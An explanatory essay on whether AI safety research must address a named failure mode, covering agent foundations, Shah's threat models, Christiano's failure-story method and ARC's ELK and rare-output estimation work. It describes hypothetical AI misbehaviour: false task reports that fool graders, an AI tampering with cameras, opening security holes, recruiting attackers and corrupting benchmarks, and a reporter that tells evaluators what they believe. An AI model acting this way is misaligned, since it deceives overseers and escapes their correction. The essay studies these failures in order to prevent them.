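# Must AI safety research target a specific failure mode to be relevant?

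## What it means for safety research to be relevant

AI safety research aims to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Some of it addresses systems already in use, such as chatbots that give out dangerous instructions. Other work addresses future systems far more capable than today's, which many researchers fear could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Nobody can test a remedy on a system that does not exist yet, so people who work on this long-run risk have to argue in advance that their research is relevant to it. They disagree about what such an argument must contain.

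Some people hold that safety research is relevant only if the researcher can name a real or hypothetical system, say how it would go wrong, and explain how the work would help prevent that. This is the failure-mode requirement. Others argue that research can lower the risk by clarifying how AI systems reason, even when nobody can connect it to a particular failure, because clearer understanding would help with many failures at once and perhaps with some that nobody has foreseen. This is the general-understanding argument.

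The disagreement has practical consequences because, as the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?*, a field's boundaries shape what its members read, whom they work with and which of them the public treats as experts.

### Alignment, failure modes and agent foundations

Alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what a person or institution wants. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) adds that the word can cover any system that tries to do this, or only one that succeeds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has used a more demanding definition. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals.

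A failure mode is a particular way an AI system could go wrong, such as deceiving the people who oversee it. The dispute over relevance concerns failures of this kind. Safety techniques also have failure modes, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) defines as conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. For example, a method that reads a model's internal representations might fail if dangerous behaviour has no stable representation.

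Training a model not to deceive its evaluators is research clearly tied to a failure. Developers commonly have people or other AI models grade a model's answers, then adjust the model to make highly graded kinds of answer more likely. If the graders cannot tell a finished task from a convincing false report of one, the false report earns the same grade for less work, and training can favour it. A researcher can address this by setting tasks whose true outcome the researcher already knows, marking false reports down, and then counting how often the model lies on fresh tasks. The link to a failure makes it clear what success would be but does not guarantee it, because the model might still learn to lie only where a check looks unlikely.

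A theory of reasoning under limited computing time addresses a problem that researchers can state in full without mentioning an AI system that does harm. Ordinary probability theory describes a reasoner that sees every logical consequence of its beliefs at once. Such a reasoner could never be unsure about a distant digit of pi, since the digit follows from the definition of pi. A real computer may have to act before it has finished the calculation, so it needs sensible odds on what the digit is. Soares and Fallenstein call this problem logical uncertainty.

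Logical uncertainty belongs to agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what reasoning, goals and decisions are for agents that are part of the world they act on. Agent foundations is a research programme, a sustained line of work with shared questions and methods, which can matter even if most of its papers lead nowhere. Soares and Fallenstein use chess to illustrate what a theory from this programme might provide. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of moves and countermoves. No machine could search the whole tree, but the description let programmers say what their practical shortcuts were approximating.

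A few people have shaped much of the argument. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, tests alignment proposals by trying to describe how each could fail. He presents this as his own way of working and does not impose it on others. Nate Soares, a former head of MIRI, argues that the institute's theoretical research helps against many failures at once. Daniel Dewey, who led the Open Philanthropy Project's work on technical AI safety, asked Soares which failures that research addressed. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski worked on agent foundations at MIRI and explained their reasons in MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities*. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, first author of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) with Irpan and colleagues, has argued that research should be judged against explicit accounts of how a catastrophe could happen.

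### Relevance, priority and funding

Someone who calls a research programme irrelevant may mean that it could not lower the risk by any route. Often, though, they mean that it is a low priority because the same researchers could do more good elsewhere, or that a particular funder should spend its money on something else. These claims depend on different facts. Priority depends on the alternatives, how many people already work on each, and how much progress is possible now. A funding decision also depends on the programme's cost, what other funders are doing, and the funder's other grants.

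MIRI's own agenda shows that research can be highly relevant to safety without being a priority. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that allowed immediate progress, had few people working on them, served alignment in particular rather than intelligence in general, and could not safely be left to future AI systems. They thought program verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software does what its specification requires, was "absolutely crucial" to extremely reliable programs, but they left it out mainly because it already had an active research community.

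Critch also separates these considerations, scoring ten research areas for how much they help prevent an existential catastrophe, how much a researcher can learn from them, and how neglected they are. He calls the scores entirely subjective. Agent foundations ranks seventh for helpfulness, with 3 out of 10. It gets 8 out of 10 for educational value, the highest mark in the survey, because he thinks it does the most to question faulty assumptions behind other safety work. The 3 could be a reason to work on something else, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that agent foundations is irrelevant, especially since Critch thinks contributions aimed at real ethical problems could be extremely helpful.

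In 2017, the safety researcher Victoria Krakovna argued that a line of work is worthwhile if it helps to cover the range of reasonable assumptions about AI. She held that MIRI's research did so because it rested on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. Her argument, quoted in a comment under *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, is a reason to fund some of the work without ranking it first. Dewey took a similar position. He doubted that MIRI's theory would prove useful but wanted some of the work to continue.

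Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. A mathematician who studies logical uncertainty in order to make future systems safer meets this test without naming a specific failure. So does work on bias, privacy and misinformation, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the field to stop treating as marginal. The test has much to recommend it as a way to define the field, but it cannot settle the dispute over long-run risk, because a project with an excellent aim and no prospect of helping also meets it.

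Judging research by its effects would be a more demanding test, and *Defining alignment research* (Ngo, 2024) explains why it is difficult to apply. Important research tends to connect subjects in ways that researchers discover only as they work, as when physicists who studied the motions of the stars arrived at laws for objects on Earth. One technique can also have opposing effects, as when training language models on human feedback made them more obedient but also more capable of carrying out tasks. And researchers who disagree about which dangers are likely will disagree about which effects are good. Ngo therefore judges research by its character, favouring work that concentrates on worst-case behaviour over average performance and on a model's cognition over its outward behaviour. He places agent foundations at the far end of both scales. His criteria avoid the need to forecast effects,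 but a project could meet both and never make any system safer.

### Four links between research and harm

Researchers who claim an effect can link their work to harm more or less closely. The closest link is between one research problem and one failure in a specified system. For example, a model might report unfinished tasks as finished. The researcher says which system fails, how it fails and what the work would change, and others can check each step.

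A research problem may instead bear on a class of failures with a common mechanism. Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, describes one such class, which he calls bad generalisation. Neural networks trained on varied tasks develop general skills. When the world changes, for instance because of a pandemic, the system uses these skills to adapt and continues to have a large effect, but it no longer does what people want. Shah doesn't specify the system's purpose or the damage it does. He lists adversarial training as one remedy, which here means deliberately searching for cases in which the system generalises badly. If this worked, it would help prevent failures across the whole class.

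Other work addresses a contributing factor, meaning a condition that does no harm alone but makes failures more likely or harder to catch. For example, people mostly cannot see how a model arrives at its outputs, and interpretability research tries to change this by studying the model's internal computations. Harding and Kirk-Giannini report that many researchers think observing behaviour will never give enough assurance, partly because a model might deceive its observers. An interpretability researcher can therefore name a failure that better tools might expose without showing that those tools would have prevented any particular instance of it.

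Researchers who aim for general understanding do not name a specific failure. In MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities*, Garrabrant and Demski write that they usually do not try to connect a research problem directly to a failure mode. They worry that current concepts of agency transfer badly to an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, and that developers who build powerful systems with those concepts will not understand what they have built. They do not expect a future system to cause trouble by being "too Bayesian", or following probability theory too faithfully.

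Critch uses arithmetic to argue for studying the basic operations of agents. Suppose an operation involving AI happens a million times. To be even 55% sure that none of the million leads to disaster, one needs an average confidence of about 99.99994% in each, because 0.9999994 raised to the millionth power is roughly 0.55. It would take millions of trial runs to support that much confidence, whereas a good theory of the operation might support it with less testing. The calculation assumes that the operations are independent. If they share a design, they may all be safe or all be unsafe together, so what matters is confidence in that design. This is still a reason to understand the design, but a weaker one than the calculation implies.

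How closely research connects to a failure is weak evidence of how much harm it would prevent. Shah's account of catastrophe centers on systems that meet conditions unlike those of their training. Critch rated the research area that studies this problem 1 out of 10 for helpfulness, below agent foundations. Both could describe the failure well, but they disagreed about how much research on it would help avoid a catastrophe.

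### Strict and loose forms of the requirement

The failure-mode requirement varies a lot in strictness, depending on which of these links satisfies it. In its strict form, a researcher must describe a particular failure in a specified system and show how the work would prevent it. In its loose form, the work only has to make some described failure, or class of failures, less likely, including by affecting a contributing factor.

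| Link to harm | What the researcher can state in advance | Strict form | Loose form |
|---|---|---|---|
| One problem, one failure | The system, how it fails, and how the work prevents it | Relevant | Relevant |
| One problem, a class of failures | A mechanism common to many failures | Relevant only with a worked example in a specified system | Relevant |
| A contributing factor | A condition that makes failures likelier or harder to catch | Not relevant | Relevant if the researcher can say which failures |
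| General understanding | A confusion about how AI systems reason or decide | Not relevant | Not relevant |

These verdicts apply to the argument a researcher can give at the time. The same theorem about logical uncertainty would move up the table if someone found a failure it helps prevent.

No one appears to have defended the strict form of the requirement in print, although a short search could easily miss a defense in a comment thread or an unpublished grant review. Rohin Shah comes closest, but he defends the loose form. In a February 2021 talk, announced in *Rohin Shah at the SSC Online Meetup*, he argued that a threat model can help researchers decide what to work on. In computer security, a threat model describes an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Shah uses the term for a story that runs from today's world to a catastrophe caused by AI, and he proposes judging research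 by how much less likely it makes that story. By this standard, any work that weakens a step in the story is relevant to some degree.

His slides also divide a complete story into a development model, which explains how people come to build a powerful AI system, and a risk model, which explains how that system leads to catastrophe. The older picture of an AI that single-mindedly maximises a goal, gathering power and resources on the way, has a risk model but no development model, so nobody can say how likely such a system is. Accounts of how training on language or by trial and error might produce powerful AI had a development model but no risk model, so they gave no guidance on what to fix. Shah offered bad generalisation as his own attempt at both parts, but concluded that the field did not yet have compelling examples. If he had treated a compelling threat model as a condition of relevance,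 he would have ruled out nearly all the safety research of the day, including his own, so his talk makes more sense as advice about how to choose problems.

A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives a different reason for thinking in terms of failure modes. People can predict that a strong chess program will win without being able to predict its moves, and the same may hold for a highly capable AI system pursuing a goal. Since nobody could check every action in advance, the textbook recommends breaking the alignment problem into failure modes that people can reason about. Soares and Fallenstein started from a similar difficulty, that systems act in situations their programmers never envisioned. They concluded that designers would need a formal understanding of why a system should be expected to behave well.

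## Testing an alignment proposal by describing how it could fail

In *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021), Paul Christiano looks for ways of training AI that never lead to what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. He tests each proposal by trying to tell a failure story, a step-by-step account of how the proposed training could produce a system that does serious harm.

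A proposal also has to be competitive, meaning that it costs little enough in money and capability that developers could use it without falling behind. Christiano rejects a proposal if he can tell any plausible story in which the result is egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive, even if the story is unlikely. This is a worst-case approach, and it works as a cycle:

1. Propose a way of training a capable AI that might avoid egregious misalignment.
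2. Tell a plausible story in which the proposal fails.
3. Add detail until the story either holds together or contradicts itself or something known about the world.
4. If the story holds, revise the proposal or replace it. If nothing seems to work, consider adding an explicit assumption about the world that rules the story out.

Christiano described what these stories look like in an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021). He usually writes a few lines of pseudocode for a program that a neural network might have learned. He then describes a simple imaginary world in which this program would do well in training, and makes an assumption about gradient descent, the procedure that gradually adjusts a network to reduce its errors. For example, the program might search through actions until it finds one it predicts will put smiling faces on camera. In the imaginary world, the easiest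 way to do this is to kill everyone and hold up smiles to the camera. Christiano then writes down what he would rather the network learned, such as a program that reports all the information it has, including that the people are dead. Finally, he looks for a training objective that would favour that program.

### Three proposals and their failure stories

Christiano's first example is an AI trained on human feedback. The AI takes input from cameras and acts through motors. Developers train one model to predict what the cameras will show after a given series of actions. People watch the predicted videos and score them, and a second model learns to predict their scores. The AI then searches for plans whose predicted videos get high scores from the second model.

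In the failure story, some plans gain influence in ways that the prediction model predicts correctly but that the people scoring the videos cannot see or understand. The AI could use this influence to tamper with the cameras and show a convincing fiction. The fiction can look much better than any future the AI could really bring about, so the search settles on a plan that secretly gathers resources to create it, without anyone having programmed the AI to deceive people.

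It's hard to picture a plan that no human could understand, so a commenter on *My research methodology* imagined dim-witted goblins training a robot about as clever as a person. The goblins want it to assemble furniture, and they score videos by how much finished furniture they show. The robot switches off its cameras, drags in furniture from the office next door and switches them on again, and the goblins conclude that it can make furniture by magic.

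Christiano thought something like the camera story was likely eventually but far from certain. He needed only that the story contradict nothing he knew. He then suggested details that would test it further. The AI might change configuration files in a way that leaves a security hole, and send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. Or, while designing a computing cluster, it might corrupt the benchmarks that people use to judge the design. If no such details fit, the story would be less plausible than it first seemed.

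His second example, iterated amplification, is meant to fix this weakness by training AI assistants to help people evaluate plans, for example by pointing out consequences they had missed. Christiano groups it with related proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

The whole family could fail when the AI has knowledge that the assistants cannot reach. Suppose an AI learns how the world works by watching a great many videos, while gradient descent searches through possible models of physics. The resulting model predicts what the cameras will show and also what happens off screen, such as what code a computer is running. These predictions are valuable and irreplaceable. But the search that found the model was far more complex than anything the trained AI can do when it runs, and it produced too many intermediate results for the AI to memorise, so nobody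 can split the search into pieces for assistants to repeat or check.

If the developers refuse to use a model they cannot check, they fall behind competitors who use one. If they use it, the AI may find a plan in which computers outside anyone's view tamper with the cameras, and the assistants cannot warn the developers. The story depends on the requirement to be competitive, because developers who could do without the model's predictions would avoid this dilemma.

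Imitative generalisation, the third example, restricts training to models that a person can understand, perhaps with help from assistants. The aim is to find one that the person finds plausible and can use to predict the videos. Someone who understands such a model might be able to work out whether the cameras have been hacked.

Christiano's story against this proposal begins with an AI that models the world in terms of atoms. It predicts what people will do by simulating their atoms, and it can easily read the video data off the simulated computer that stores it. The model doesn't specify which atoms make up a person or a camera, because it can predict the videos without that information.

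Adding such a statement would make the model more useful to people but lower its score in the search. One simple way to score a model is to multiply how probable it seems beforehand by how probable it makes the data. If a statement linking atoms to people has a probability of one in eight, given everything else in the model, and leaves the predictions unchanged, adding it divides the score by eight. The search would therefore favour the model without the statement, and people could use that model to predict every pixel without being able to tell what was happening to anyone.

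Christiano found that this story was impossible, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world and would have to simulate itself atom by atom. But the story was easy to repair. Although the AI would have to use shortcuts for some parts of the world, its concepts could still be lower-level than the ones people use, or simply foreign to them. The search could then leave out the link to human concepts for the same reason as before. Christiano concluded that the repaired story could probably happen, and went back to improving or replacing the proposal.

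A commenter asked why people would not notice that they could learn nothing from the model about the things they cared about, and order a new search. They might, and then they would not trust a plan they could not judge. But they would still need a search that finds a better model, and the story describes why this search does not find one. If they had to do without the model altogether, the proposal might instead fail because it is uncompetitive.

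### The search for counterexamples

Christiano wants to show that there is a single proposal that works in every plausible world, or ∃p ∀w S(p, w), where S(p, w) means that proposal p is safe and competitive in plausible world w. It would be much easier to find a different proposal for each world, but developers wouldn't know which one to use because they don't know which world they are in.

A reply in the comment thread pointed out that programmers solve problems of the same form with counterexample-guided synthesis, in which a computer writes a program by repeatedly correcting its failures. In software, a counterexample is a combination of inputs that makes a program fail (Huang, Meyer and Oriol, *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification*, 2026). The computer starts with any candidate program and searches for a counterexample. If there is one, the computer adds it to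 a list, finds a new candidate that works on everything in the list, and searches again. It stops when no counterexample exists.

Suppose a computer has to write a program that returns the larger of two numbers. Its first candidate always returns the first number, which fails on 2 and 5. The second always returns the second number, which is right for 2 and 5 but wrong for 5 and 2. The third compares the numbers and returns the larger, and no input makes it fail. At each stage, the computer looked either for one bad input or for a program that handled a short list of inputs. Both searches are easier than considering every program and every input together.

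Researchers also use the technique with language models. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, a language model proposes regular expressions (formulas for patterns in text), and a verifier returns strings that each expression gets wrong.

Christiano's cycle resembles program synthesis in that each failure story is a counterexample to a proposal. But a computer can run a program to confirm that an input breaks it, and for some programs it can show that no such input exists. Nobody can run a story about a future AI to confirm that a proposal would fail, and when researchers stop finding such stories, it may only be because they lack imagination.

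Christiano is also less strict about his list of failures than synthesis is, where every new candidate has to pass all the earlier tests. On AXRP, he explained that he first designs an algorithm for one case alone. Only later does he try to unify his solutions into one algorithm that handles every case, a step he called "mostly a formality" at that stage of the work. Fixes for separate stories would not show that any single proposal survives them all, so much of the argument would eventually depend on the unification that Christiano postponed.

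### Why Christiano works on the worst case

Most ways of avoiding egregious misalignment depend on facts about neural networks that nobody knows yet, such as what they learn and how they change as they grow. Christiano hoped to find a proposal that would work whatever those facts turned out to be. He accepted that this might be impossible but gave three reasons why it could be easier than it sounds.

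Thinking of one way a proposal could fail is often quicker than working out how it would behave in practice, so a researcher can test many proposals in a short time. A proposal that has to work everywhere also has to work in simple, extreme cases, which are easier to reason about. Because the researcher considers a wide range of futures, the result does not depend on a forecast of what AI will look like or how fast it will advance.

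A commenter accepted the last of these reasons but doubted the other two. The commenter argued that one failure story is enough to reject a proposal, but accepting it requires confidence that there are none, and that a solution that works in toy cases may not work in practice. Christiano replied that no proposal was close to passing even the toy cases, so the quick cycle would be useful for a while. This is a good reason to begin with toy cases, but it gives less assurance about what happens once a proposal passes them. Christiano called that an open question, though he suspected that such a proposal would have roughly the right shape.

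Many people also doubted stories in which a neural network learns something as tidy as a simulation of physics. Christiano agreed that real networks would be messier. But he expected powerful ones to take steps that resemble logical deduction or physical modelling, and he knew of no proposal that worked because a network was complicated. People are more likely to understand some part of a larger, messier network, but less likely to understand all of it. A proposal that fails on simple reasoning would therefore probably fail on complicated reasoning too.

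He estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that "looks like it works", meaning that nobody can tell a plausible story about how it leads to egregious misalignment. On AXRP he put the chance of a good algorithm for something like deep learning at about 50-50. He admitted that the estimate came largely from optimistic intuitions. One was that problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear explanation of why none exists. Another was that modern machine learning relies on simple algorithms that looked good on paper and then scaled well.

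Christiano also had the intuition that egregious misalignment is a strange enough failure that careful design should prevent it. He compared it to opening a compressed file and having the computer start sending every keystroke to a stranger. Badly written software may allow this, but good software should not, regardless of the facts about compression. One commenter objected that strong optimisation for almost any goal would produce deception and resistance by default, and that nobody could yet write the code to prevent them. Christiano agreed that the failure could be the default without special precautions, but did not think this made it unavoidable. His comparison, however, shows only that a solution is conceivable.

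Christiano said on AXRP that other researchers expected him to spend years going in circles until he gave up. Some were people around MIRI, who were very pessimistic about aligning anything like deep learning, and others were at AI companies and expected existing techniques to do fairly well. He placed himself between the two groups. He set a rough deadline, saying he would probably know by the end of 2022 whether the theoretical work was going anywhere.

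### Two kinds of victory

The best outcome for Christiano would be a precise algorithm for which every attempt to tell a failure story fails, which he would then build to see how it works. He expected the case for its safety to rest on convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to break it, not on a proof. Experiments would still have to measure important quantities, such as whether training an aligned system costs 1.01 or 101 times as much as training an unaligned one. He expected this applied work to eventually exceed the theoretical work by orders of magnitude, and he thought there was about a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter.

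The other victory would come if every proposal broke and no new ones appeared. Christiano would then try to combine the failure stories into a general account of why alignment might be impossible. In the comments, Ofer tried to tell such a story about every competitive proposal that relies on helper models. Suppose no model is both capable enough to help make other models safe and simple enough for people to check unaided. Then developers will at some point have to train a helper that could be egregiously misaligned, with nothing to protect them from it. Ofer compared this to evolution, which may have produced no creature between the first mammals and humans that met both conditions.

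An explanation of why alignment is impossible in the worst case would still be useful. It might identify a simple situation in which misalignment seems inevitable, or an assumption about the world that any successful proposal would need. One assumption Christiano was willing to make is strategy stealing, which holds roughly that people with aligned AI could do whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence.

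This second victory brings Christiano closer to the general-understanding argument. He starts from particular failures, but he would count explaining what many of them have in common as a success. On the blog TurnTrout, the alignment researcher Alex Turner recommends a similar cycle of breaking a solution and understanding why it broke. He warns that the aim is to understand the problem deeply, not to pass a set of test cases.

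The method also doesn't apply to much of the research in dispute. A theorem about logical uncertainty is not a proposal for training an AI, so there is no failure story to tell about it. Turning Christiano's test of proposals into a test of relevance would require a separate argument that research matters only if it leads to such a proposal. Christiano did not argue this, and on AXRP he said that he sometimes did theory because he was a theorist, not because he thought it was the best approach.

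### When a story is good enough

The method depends on being able to tell a good failure story from a bad one. Shah, who created the Alignment Newsletter, liked the method but did not see how to make that distinction. In his summary for the newsletter, he wrote that one basic reason to worry about any trained AI is that people cannot fully control what patterns of thought it learns or how these will behave in new circumstances. It seemed to him that he could give this as a failure story for every proposal, so if it counts, no proposal can pass.

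Christiano replied that a story has to end with something bad happening and explain how it came about. He would start from the bare claim that an AI decides to kill people in some new situation, then ask what kind of model would do that after performing well in training. He would try to refute the story by finding a different model that performed even better in training or was easier to learn, since training would probably produce that one instead. If he could not find one, he would add more detail to the story and try again.

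Shah then made his worry more definite. Developers train a model but fail to consider some circumstance. The model learns a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance they did consider but fails in this one, which then arises in the real world. Shah could not say what the circumstance was, because the developers could presumably think of anything he could. But there might well be one, so the story seemed to him plausible by Christiano's standard.

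Christiano agreed that the decision involves discretion. He would still want to know what about the rule and the circumstance led the AI to kill people. He could ask for more detail about any part of a story, but only a limited number of times before admitting that it seemed plausible enough, since nobody could specify all of a model's billions of parameters. Shah replied that he did not think he could reproduce Christiano's intuitions, though he meant this as a comment on himself, not on the method's value.

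Christiano's method asks for detail because a story that names no specific circumstance gives a researcher nothing to fix, so it is of little use in designing the next algorithm. Such a story may still describe a real danger, and supporters of general understanding worry about the failures that nobody can yet describe. The method can reduce this danger by prompting researchers to think of more circumstances in which an algorithm could fail, but it cannot show that they have found them all.

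Christiano's own history with iterated amplification shows how much room there is for judgment, since a failure story did not automatically send him back to look for a new proposal. Shah recalled that people had raised hard cases early on, such as translation between two languages when each human evaluator knows only one. Christiano replied that he had probably always been able to tell some story about how amplification might fail, but until mid-2017 he thought it could work without many big changes. By early 2018 he had concluded that it needed fundamentally new ingredients. He explained that he had been less clear at first about what worst-case safety required, and that there is no sharp line between changing an algorithm a lot and replacing it.

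This judgment may be difficult to teach. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* notes that Christiano's published accounts describe the overall cycle but lack detail about its steps.

A commenter tried to make the standard clearer by comparing it with four others:

| Standard | What satisfies the researcher | Who the commenter expected to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | A story about how the proposal works | Many AI companies |
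| Typical case | After a hard search for failures, failure does not seem the most likely outcome | Companies with large, respected safety teams |
| Worst case | After a hard search, no plausible failure comes to mind | Christiano |
| Ordinary paranoia | After a hard search, no logically and physically possible failure comes to mind | Nobody in particular |
| Security mindset | In addition, an explicit argument for safety from concrete premises, each very likely to be true | MIRI |

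The commenter asked what "plausible" meant, since a loose definition would turn the worst-case standard into ordinary paranoia and a strict one would turn it into the typical-case standard. Christiano saw no need for a firm line between the worst case and ordinary paranoia. He thought the most plausible remaining failure would become less plausible as the work went on, until it was obviously absurd. Researchers could then ask why failure stories seemed impossible and try to write the explicit argument that the security mindset requires, though he expected experiments to have replaced more of the theory by then.

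Describing how a proposal could fail is more useful for improving it than for approving it. Researchers can agree that a failure story exposes a serious weakness without agreeing on how implausible the remaining stories must be before the proposal is acceptable. A company deciding whether to release a system has to set that threshold. It also needs to know how likely the failures are, and a worst-case story shows only that training could produce a dangerous system.

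### The comparison with cryptography

Christiano's best example of vague stories leading to a precise science is cryptography. He wrote that early in the field's modern period, cryptographers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret. These stories gradually developed into definitions such as semantic security. Roughly, an encryption scheme is semantically secure if an eavesdropper with realistic computing power learns nothing about a message from its encrypted form, except perhaps its length. Researchers could then try to prove that a scheme met the definition. They also worked with intuitive ideas of "cheating" and "learning" before they could define a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

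If alignment developed in the same way, researchers would eventually stop arguing about which stories were plausible and start proving things about a shared definition. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since taken up more mathematical problems. Christiano acknowledged that most of theoretical computer science passes quickly through the informal stage. He also noted that the two fields would still differ, because a theorist can write down every point and line of a network on which an algorithm runs slowly, but not everything that happens in a story about the world.

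Wei Dai drew the opposite lesson from cryptography and asked why the field had not made Christiano much more pessimistic. He linked to an article about systems that had failed despite purported proofs of security. A valid proof can fail to protect a system if it leaves out something an attacker can do. Dai also asked what Christiano would do if nobody could be very confident in the definitions, assumptions and proofs behind an alignment argument.

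Christiano answered that such failures usually did not surprise theorists. He strongly expected that if experts had formally examined the systems in the article at all, people had described possible attacks before anyone built them. But he thought people seldom cared enough about security to act on the warnings. As he understood it, cryptographers did not expect their proofs to rule out every attack. He guessed that even SSH, a widely used protocol for remote login, had a known weakness that its security proof did not cover. He was also less convinced that alignment resembled security, because the main goal of alignment is to avoid creating an adversary.

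Christiano conceded that he might become more pessimistic if he reviewed cases where experts' analyses had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways. His reply depends on what he expected those cases to show, so it does not settle the disagreement. Even if he is right, developers would have to act on warnings, and in computer security they have often ignored them. Before using an algorithm where failure would be catastrophic, he wanted proofs of whatever properties could be proved, attempts to find inputs that made the system misbehave, and tests in which developers deliberately made the training as bad as the safety argument allowed.

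## Mathematical research that began from a described failure

ARC turned Christiano's story about an AI that tampers with cameras into a research problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). Christiano, Cotra and Xu pointed out that the model predicting the footage "knows" about the tampering, in the sense that it has to take the tampering into account to predict what the cameras will show. They asked how to train the model to report such facts, and called this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). By 2026, ARC's researchers were working on problems about random matrices and random logical formulas, which often did not involve AI.

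### A reporter that repeats what people believe

ARC often uses the example of a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. Developers add a reporter, a component that reads the model's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on cases where people think they know the answer.

Two different reporters would do well in this training. An honest one translates the information in the model into plain language. The other predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. They give the same answers whenever people judge the footage correctly, so training on those cases does not favor the honest one. But if a thief hangs a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the honest reporter answers that the diamond is gone, and the other answers that it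 is still there.

More training cases of this kind would not help, because labelers who are fooled by the photograph will mark the honest answer wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* applies the same reasoning to a language model that says whatever its questioner is most likely to believe, and so answers yes when asked whether it is now completely honest.

### Arguments that stop short of proof

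ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes looking at why the model makes a prediction. Normally it predicts footage of a diamond because a diamond is in front of the lens. After the theft, it predicts the same footage because of the photograph. If researchers had an explanation of the normal case, they could raise an alarm whenever the model predicted footage of a diamond and the explanation did not account for the prediction. This method, called mechanistic anomaly detection, doesn't need a list of ways to tamper with a camera, so it might catch a trick that nobody had thought of.

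Nobody has precisely defined what counts as an explanation of a neural network's behaviour. A mathematical proof would be precise, but ARC thinks proof is too strict a standard for large networks. Tests show only what a network does on the inputs someone has tried.

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) looked for something in between. Mathematicians often estimate a quantity by treating its parts as unrelated until someone finds a connection. Christiano and his coauthors call this habit the presumption of independence and credit it to earlier mathematicians.

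For example, suppose a program raises an alarm if three conditions all hold, and each condition holds for half of all inputs. Without further information, the presumption of independence gives the alarm a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8.

Then someone looks inside the program. Each condition depends on three coin flips and holds if at least two are heads, but the first two conditions share a flip. If the shared flip is heads, each of the two needs at least one head from its other two flips, which has probability 3/4. If it is tails, each needs two heads, which has probability 1/4. The chance that both hold is ½ × (3/4)² + ½ × (1/4)², or 5/16. Multiplying by 1/2 for the third condition gives 5/32.

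The estimate has risen from 0.125 to about 0.156 without anyone running the program. It is still based on the presumption that the remaining flips are independent, and another connection could change it again. A valid proof can't be overturned this way, but this kind of argument can be available when a proof is not.

Christiano and his co-authors wanted an algorithm that would take a quantity and a set of such arguments and return a best guess. They called it a heuristic estimator. Their main open problem was whether any estimator could accept sound arguments without accepting spurious ones. For instance, someone who reported only the connections that lower an estimate could make a dangerous program look safe. They proposed conditions for a good estimator and described a simple candidate that proved inadequate. In a later *Research update*, ARC tried to formalise the idea that an estimator's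 errors should be unpredictable, but rejected its definition after meeting obstacles even with a small, simple set of arguments.

A formal account of these arguments might supply the definition missing from the vault problem. On AXRP in 2023, Mark Xu discussed the hope that making heuristic reasoning mathematical would let researchers say exactly what counts as an anomaly in a network's workings.

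### Estimating rare outputs

ARC also proposed using heuristic arguments for cases where a model behaves well on nearly every input but catastrophically on a rare one. Ordinary testing would probably miss the rare input. In low probability estimation, researchers try to work out from the model's structure how likely the bad output is, even if nobody has seen it.

*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the advantage with a detector that classes an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a one-in-a-million probability. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸. Estimating that by random testing would take around 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the conditions separately would take about 3 million. But the second method depends on being right about how the conditions are related. If two of them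 always held together, the true probability would be one in 10¹², a million times higher than the estimate.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested the idea on small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, using a task that involved no catastrophe. A transformer reads text and picks the next token, which is a word or part of one. Wu and Hilton tried to estimate how often it would pick a particular token when the text was drawn at random from a specified source, such as hexadecimal characters or English words. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and ran the models on billions of inputs to find the true probabilities.

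They compared two families of methods. The first searches for inputs that make the token more likely, then corrects the estimate to account for the search. This resembles red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The second uses the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output, to extrapolate from ordinary inputs to rare ones. The best method of this type splits the activations into two parts and assumes they are independent. It can then pair any first part with any second part, so 1,000 real inputs yield a million combinations.

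The search methods were more accurate than the independence method. In two of the models, the better search method had average errors of 2.2 and 3.2 across eight sources of text, compared with 3.8 and 4.9 for the independence method and 6.5 and 6.9 for a method that always gives the same guess. At least one search method beat the independence method on every source in both models. Hilton, now ARC's vice president of research, nevertheless stressed in his talk *Low probability estimation* that methods using the network's internals still beat naive sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) has since tested another activation-based estimator on the same task.

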